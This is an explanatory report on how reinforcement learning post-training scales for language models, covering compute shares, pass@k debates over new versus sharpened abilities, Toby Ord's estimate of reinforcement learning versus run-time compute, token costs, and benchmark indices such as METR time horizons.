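On the invented curve, raising the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.70 would lift the pass rate at 100,000 hours by nine points, while using ten times the compute would lift it by two. *DeepSearch* (2025) makes a similar case with an experiment on a small mathematics model. After 3,000 steps of ordinary training, more of the same improved the model slowly, while training with a structured search through possible solutions improved it faster.

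### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of model size. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The failure rate L followed a power law:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

C is compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns:

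k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum efficiency, K_max. Doubling its size raises this to two-thirds of K_max, and doubling it again raises it to four-fifths. Larger models always learn faster, but each doubling adds less. In the experiments, the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same total compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because it needed less compute per step and could train for more steps.

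With constants fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, the formula predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. It also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though these scored lower at similar sizes.

This power law has no ceiling, unlike the S-curve, probably because the runs ended earlier. Tan and colleagues describe their constant slope as a feature of the period of rapid improvement, and the steep middle of an S-curve looks much like a power law. Their result describes that period well but provides little evidence about what happens afterward.

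They also found that developers can reuse problems far more often than text. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting, where a model learns its practice problems at the expense of new ones. In pre-training, repeated text loses much of its value after about 16 passes. Developers can probably reuse problems more because the model writes new attempts each time, so it never trains on quite the same material twice.

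Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores on unseen mathematics problems at every level of difficulty, but scores on code and science barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants broad gains therefore needs training tasks in many fields. Progress at this stage may be limited by a shortage of good tasks with reliable checks.

### A warning from games

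The Chinchilla rule gives the best model size for each compute budget. Whether reinforcement learning has an equivalent is harder to test on language models because every run is expensive. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this on small programs that learn to play video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a little below Chinchilla's 0.5.

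The researchers then predicted the best model size for a compute budget ten times the largest one used in the fit. Their prediction was 31 per cent too high for Starpilot and 3 per cent too high for Craftax, but models of the predicted sizes played almost as well as the best ones. A final Craftax run, with another tenfold increase in compute, scored 54.0 per cent. The previous best was 20.6 per cent, although the new run also used over 30 times as much game experience.

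Both final runs finished about 80 Elo points below the researchers' prediction. Elo rates players' skill by comparing them with one another, as in chess. Elo ratings rose smoothly with compute, but the average game score was too irregular to extrapolate. Whether researchers find a scaling law can therefore depend on which measure they use.

Craftax also departed from the expected pattern. A larger model was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14, and ahead again at 10^15. The researchers think that players first learned to fight enemies, then dropped this skill for a more rewarding one, entering a dungeon. Swapping skills doesn't require a larger model, so the smaller one gained from seeing more of the game. They conclude that no single law is likely to hold for every environment. The exponents may not transfer to language models, which train on far more complex tasks, but language models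 also train on mixtures of tasks that can compete with one another.

### The share of compute

DeepSeek has published enough figures to show how quickly this stage has grown.

| Model | What the figure covers | Chip-hours | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | not given | over 10% |

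The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's pre-training at 2.664 million chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues give a figure of 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports only that post-training used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and that figure includes more than reinforcement learning.

Post-training's share thus rose more than fiftyfold in a year. DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute at this stage. For V3.2, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, trained a single model on their output, and then applied reinforcement learning to that model. It also generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. DeepSeek reports that the result performed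 about as well as GPT-5, but the company changed so much at once that the comparison can't show how much the extra compute contributed.

Among closed models, Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Growth this fast can't last, since two tenfold increases would take reinforcement learning from 3.75 per cent of pre-training compute to nearly four times pre-training compute. A tenfold increase added little to the total budget when reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, it can only grow about as fast as the total budget, and each step along the S-curve becomes a major expense.

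### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. If it only improves reliability, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and progress in this stage depends on progress in pre-training and mid-training.

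DeepSeek's own account leaned towards the view that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model had already seen a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The number of attempts can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 per cent of attempts, and after training it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. The trained model is likely to score higher with one attempt, but the base model is likely to score higher with several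 hundred, because it will probably solve both problems at least once.

| | One attempt per problem | 256 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Real models behaved similarly. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The pattern held for mathematics, code and problems with images. During one training run, the success rate for a single attempt on the practice problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

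One objection is that a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The result was the same for programming problems, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, so it might have written them itself, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than their base model at every number of attempts, so the limit does not apply to all kinds of post-training.

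Even if the base model sets a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, trained models could still improve a lot before reaching it. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms, and with every one, the trained model's score for one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score for 256 attempts. They left open whether much longer training could take a model past the base model's limit.

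### Replies from longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model learned solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests this more directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Throughout training, the researchers retested the model on problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, including problems from a benchmark outside the training material. But as training went on, the model also lost more and more problems that it used to solve, so the total number of solvable problems hid these gains. When the researchers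 updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems on the hard benchmarks in 256 attempts than the base model did.

This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning only reshuffles abilities a model already has, but 256 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solved problems may be ones the model could already solve on rare occasions, and training made it succeed more often.

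The distinction between learning new skills and sharpening existing ones matters less for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a solution fails if any of its steps fails. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 98 per cent per step, the model succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. It can now solve a problem that no practical number of attempts would have solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

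Models can also combine known steps in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They did better when the calculation divided evenly into parts than when it formed one long chain.

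Inventing a strategy seems to be much harder than improving one the model already has. In a controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) taught some models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by using either method at random. All three groups were about equally accurate before reinforcement learning. During it, the models with one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but their accuracy stalled at 50 to 60 per cent, and none discovered the other strategy. The models with both learned which to use and improved further. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in school and competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning greatly improved separate skills but accuracy was near zero in most tests that needed a new approach.

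### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the models trained and on what data. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

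Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to reasoning) that were absent early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Both findings can be right, because one part of a model may change while another stays the same.

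A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes an emerging consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to what the base model can do. Where the model already succeeds, training makes success more frequent. Near the edge of its ability, training may produce new behaviour. The survey also cites a mathematical proof that a model can't learn if it never succeeds at anything it practises. The proof does not rule out learning from problems the model sometimes solves and applying the lesson to harder ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue saw this in their small models, which improved on problems the base model almost never solved.

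The evidence fits this middle position better than either extreme. Khatri and colleagues' finding that larger models have higher ceilings fits too, since we would expect that if the base model sets much of the limit. But most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, short runs, and problems with a single right answer. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that models might discover more through long exchanges with an environment, such as running code and reacting to the results.

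The lost breadth may leave a mathematician or programmer who can check hundreds of attempts automatically worse off, although a person who asks one question and gets one answer gains from the reliability and won't miss the rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where the right answer turns up in only a minority of attempts. On these problems, training can strengthen the more common wrong answer until the right one disappears. Most of the benefit of the paper's proposed correction came from protecting these problems.

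## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers longer as well as better, so a reasoning model's score combines two gains. The model gives better answers with the same number of tokens, and it has learned to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. The developer pays for the training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

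### Splitting one model's gain

Ord separated the gain at a fixed length from the gain due to longer reasoning for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He took this model to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 can reason briefly or at length, so he plotted its score against the number of tokens it wrote. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is slightly below that line, and the gap is the gain at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

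| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| A mock version of AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared the same two models and credited about half of the gain to training. It measured the gain as the increase in pre-training compute that the older model would have needed to reach the same score, which was roughly tenfold. To isolate the effect of training, it used Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning switched off. But that version still produced two to three times as many tokens as the older model, so some of the half credited to training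 came from longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for.

His 82 per cent is the part of the gain that a user misses by not paying for longer answers. It doesn't follow that training contributed only the other 18 per cent. The older model would probably not have reached the same score by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use the extra length.

### From OpenAI's curves to Ord's rule

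In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates how much a developer gains from more reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the success rate on AIME as compute increases about a hundredfold. More run-time compute raised the success rate from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.

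A gain that takes k times as much run-time compute therefore takes about k² times as much reinforcement learning compute. For example, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times as much run-time compute, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Run-time compute with the same benefit |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times |
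| 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

These multiples are rough, because a small error in the slope produces a large error in the multiple. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 4,300 times the compute, whereas Ord's figure of 10,000 assumes 15 points. A later OpenAI graph, covering the training of o1 and its successor o3, shows a slope closer to Ord's. Success on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

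Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. This second comparison is weak support for the rule, because Ord used the rule itself to infer GPT-5's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The first is also uncertain, because Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from a newer base model than o1 did. If so, part of the threefold saving came from pre-training, and reinforcement learning contributed even less than Ord estimates.

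He calls his comparison with pre-training an educated guess. In two earlier estimates, one from research on board games, a hundredfold increase in training compute had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in run-time compute. By his rule, matching the gain from the hundredfold increase in training compute between early GPT generations would therefore take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

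### Why the early gains were cheap

A poor return on reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny share of training compute. The table shows how total training compute grows with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
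| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

By Ord's rule, the increase in each row brings the same improvement as using about three times as many tokens per answer. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on pre-training and $2 billion a year on answering its customers. The first tenfold increase costs it $90 million once. Tripling the length of every answer instead would cost $4 billion more each year, so the extra training is much cheaper. The third increase costs $9 billion. The company would need more than two years of savings on tokens to recover that, and it would probably have replaced the model by then.

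The common reply that reinforcement learning has been cheap to scale is therefore correct, and Ord agrees with it. He estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would cost nearly a million times as much. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, it would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

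With Grok 4, xAI may already have used up the cheap increases in reinforcement learning compute, since a chart from the launch suggests that the model's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pre-training. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord thought the other leading laboratories had a little further to go. He expected roughly one more tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matched pre-training, and another after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run of that size. He therefore expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026.

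### How firm the rule is

The most direct reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought but doubts the figure of 10,000, because the o1 graphs have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had already found a later version with the numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range. But the estimate still relies on a few points from one company. Ord's only evidence about other companies is that their models are about as good as OpenAI's, which makes it unlikely that any of them gets much better returns.

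The more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points out that the ScaleRL recipe of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as an older standard algorithm, though in tests that used far less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, ten times the reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as ten times the run-time compute, removing the disadvantage in Ord's rule. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the budget.

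Changing the training method can raise accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 36 billion parameters on competitive programming. Its accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, much as in Ord's graphs. With ordinary training, accuracy levelled off at about 33 per cent, with some 70,000 tokens per attempt. When the team first trained the model to judge whether existing solutions were correct, accuracy reached about 38 per cent with a similar number of tokens.

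The team also changed how training rewarded long answers. The original rule gave full reward to any correct answer of up to 90,000 tokens and no reward to longer ones. The new rule set a random limit between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens for each attempt, so a correct answer of 75,000 tokens earned the reward half the time. This favored shorter answers, and accuracy then rose faster with length. Both changes improved answers at a fixed length, and Ord finds that this part of the gain is small.

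The same experiment shows why reinforcement learning comes to need so much compute. The model takes all the earlier tokens into account when it writes a new one, so the compute for an attempt grows with the square of its length. At an average of about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took four hours on 256 chips. Even without that effect, longer attempts could explain much of Ord's poor slope. If attempts grow in proportion to the number of training steps, ten times as many steps take 100 times the compute. A gain that depended only on the number of steps would then look half as steep when plotted against compute instead of steps.

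Zhang and colleagues got past this limit by using more computation at run time instead. The model worked on each problem in 16 separate threads, checking and revising its solution up to 16 times in each. Its single final answer was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts was, and it outscored GPT-5 on 456 hard problems. This took an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, about a hundred times as many as one ordinary attempt.

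### The same score for fewer tokens

Ord's rule compares ways of reaching a higher score, but the cost of reaching a given score has also been falling quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell by a factor of only about three over those eight months, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

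Training can make a model's reasoning more concise, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Larger models may also need less reasoning. In *OckBench* (2025), the bigger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family solved the same problems with significantly fewer tokens than the smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-5.2 in mathematics and code but used over five times as many tokens. Comparing token counts between models requires some care because tokenizers differ. Anthropic's switch to a new tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 increased token counts by up to 35 per cent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*.

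Cheaper chips and more efficient software bring the price down further. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance falls about five- to tenfold a year, which matches Epoch AI's rough estimate. At that rate, something that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years.

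This is a strong argument against the claim that high run-time costs will last, but it doesn't make capabilities cheap when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, which supports Ord. The benchmark prices may also make small models look like better value than they are. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI warns that models trained this way do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere.

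### Longer tasks or more thinking per task

A rising token count can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. A program that takes an engineer a day to write needs more tokens than one that takes an hour, however capable the model is. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes measuring the cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If models do longer tasks at a constant fraction, their progress doesn't depend on spending more relative to the cost of human labor. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the article doesn't measure it, and its graphs use invented data.

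*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, comes closest to measuring this. It uses METR's chart of model performance against spending, and divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it. By this measure, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3.

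Models were much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task ($13 an hour) and $240 for a two-hour task ($120 an hour), so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. GPT-5 also fails about half of the two-hour tasks. The cloud company DoiT divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate, which would make each solved two-hour task cost about $480, twice the engineer's price.

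By Redwood's standard, the last part of GPT-5's gain did come from run-time compute, because the cost rose from about a tenth of the human cost to the full human cost. But Ord cautions that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the estimates may be several times too high. The chart also covers few models, all of them now old. For mid-2026, DoiT cites costs measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of $1.04 per test task for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Those tasks differ from METR's, so the figures can't show whether the cost per hour of human work has risen or fallen since.

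### Which kind of ceiling this is

Ord's evidence suggests that cost limits the use of longer reasoning. At the edge of what a model can do, each further gain multiplies the cost of every answer, and at some point a person is cheaper. But falling prices make today's most expensive results affordable within a few years, so cost delays the practical use of new abilities more than it prevents it. For a laboratory that wants to solve an important problem once, the price may hardly matter.

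Ord's complaint is that the curves he relies on rise slowly, but they also rise smoothly, so no scaling law has failed here. Individual models do reach a point where more tokens stop helping, as all the models in METR's chart eventually did. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large improvement when reasoning was switched on and little after that, partly because the models used only 7 to 20 per cent of the tokens they were allowed at the medium setting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets brought substantial gains, though the size of the gains varied sharply between benchmarks. It notes that a benchmark with weak gains may show larger ones with different tools or a different way of dividing the compute. A plateau of this sort applies to one model in one set-up, and a better-trained model can go further.

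A shortage of chips may matter sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents would grow 4.6-fold over the year to November 2026. At that pace, capacity would take three years to grow enough to give every answer 100 times as much compute, even if the number of questions stayed the same. Demand can grow much faster. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use was recently doubling about every month, which would multiply it 4,000-fold over a year if it continued. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a crunch would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

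Ord's most far-reaching claim is that longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. He wrote this when pre-training seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's pre-training loss fell during 2026, which weakens his claim. Epoch AI also observes that models' ability to reason without writing anything down appears to be improving exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. Tasks that once took a long chain of thought may therefore need far fewer tokens, though possibly from larger models that cost more per token.

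## From lower loss to measured capability

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss from its training compute fairly well, but customers pay for models that solve their problems, and loss predicts that ability much less reliably. Some researchers have reported sudden jumps in ability like those Kaplan and colleagues warned about in 2020.

### Sudden abilities or strict scoring

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and larger ones have them. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply, even though loss fell smoothly throughout. If abilities arrive this way, researchers can't forecast them from tests on small models.

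Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
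| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 70 to 90 per cent adds 32. A test that gave partial credit would show steady improvement.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the strict score is the relevant one for a programmer. But forecasters can apply Schaeffer's point by measuring the probability that small models assign to the right answer, which lets them see progress long before the pass rate rises.

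Lower loss on the right answer doesn't always improve a model's score on multiple-choice questions, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose further training raises the probability of the right option from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of a wrong option from 0.10 to 0.35. The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model now picks the wrong one.

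### What a given amount of compute can buy

Post-training weakens the link further, since two models with the same pre-training compute can end up with very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. They avoided the single best score because leaderboards contain many outliers. They used about 5,000 existing test results for open models and tested roughly 2,400 more models themselves.

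An S-shaped curve fitted these attainable scores about as well as a more flexible alternative:

q(C) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

- q(C) is the attainable score for a model with pre-training compute C.
- y₀ is the score at very low compute.
- y₀ + H is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply.

The next table gives the attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP, a little less than twice Chinchilla's compute.

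| Benchmark | Main subject | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mix of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 42.4% |

To see whether the curves hold over time, the team sorted the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 per cent. On mathematics and, to a smaller extent, instruction following, too many newer models beat the curve fitted to the earliest period, because developers had found ways to get more out of the same pre-training compute.

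The 2-point agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve drawn far too high would have 100 per cent of the models below it and so would also be off by only 2 points. The team also used a second measure that penalises such a curve. By that measure, the S-curve's error on later models was about 21 per cent lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute, so compute clearly helps to predict the attainable score. But the team checked newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones covered, so the test doesn't show what a run ten times larger than any before it would achieve.

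Comparing base models with post-trained ones is more useful for the dispute about ceilings. Base models already scored close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Base models trained with more compute also sometimes did worse than smaller ones, whereas the limit for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. A base model with disappointing test scores may therefore still have gained abilities that post-training can bring out.

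Models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed under the old curves. The main exception was again mathematics, where the improvement came almost entirely from models with a lot of pre-training compute.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period of progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) tracks scores on MMLU, which rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93. Someone who looked only at MMLU would therefore conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

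Statisticians solve this problem for school exams by estimating the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI built an index of mathematical ability for models in this way:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 50 per cent of the time. One, two and three more units of ability raise this to 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Equal gains in ability therefore raise the score less and less near the top, and the formula corrects for this.

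The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea across subjects. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for using one number. They broke the scores on their six benchmarks into independent components and found that three explained about 95 per cent of the variation, but only the largest clearly rose with pre-training compute. A single index can therefore capture most of the improvement that comes from compute, though it may hide a skill that compute does not improve.

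Epoch AI tested whether the index's faster rise since 2024 also appears in other measures. It tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve only to the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the following six months.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For individual measures, several steadily steepening curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't determine the exact rate.

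The remaining measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. It showed no sign of acceleration, as a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch suggests this may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically, and nobody has shown that progress has sped up more generally.

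### Time horizons at the edge of the test

METR's time horizon avoids abstract points by expressing ability as working time. METR paid programmers to do a range of tasks and timed them, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Lee gives these figures:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
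| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

To estimate how long a task a model can complete, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't. METR's hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on its estimate. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20.

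This uncertainty affects the long-run trend less than the recent one. If GPT-4's horizon was exactly 4 minutes, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval and every 3.5 months at the high end, which is fast either way. Over the six months after GPT-5, the same interval is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from six weeks to eight months. The chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up in early 2026.

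Longer tasks would fix the problem, but they are expensive to set up. Timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Some forecasters instead convert index scores into time horizons. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR had measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate applies a rule beyond the models it was derived from, and Naam's figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google are far lower.

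### How much better methods contribute

A rising index doesn't show why scores improved. To separate the effects of more compute and better methods, researchers usually use effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it and uses as much compute as before has three times the effective compute.

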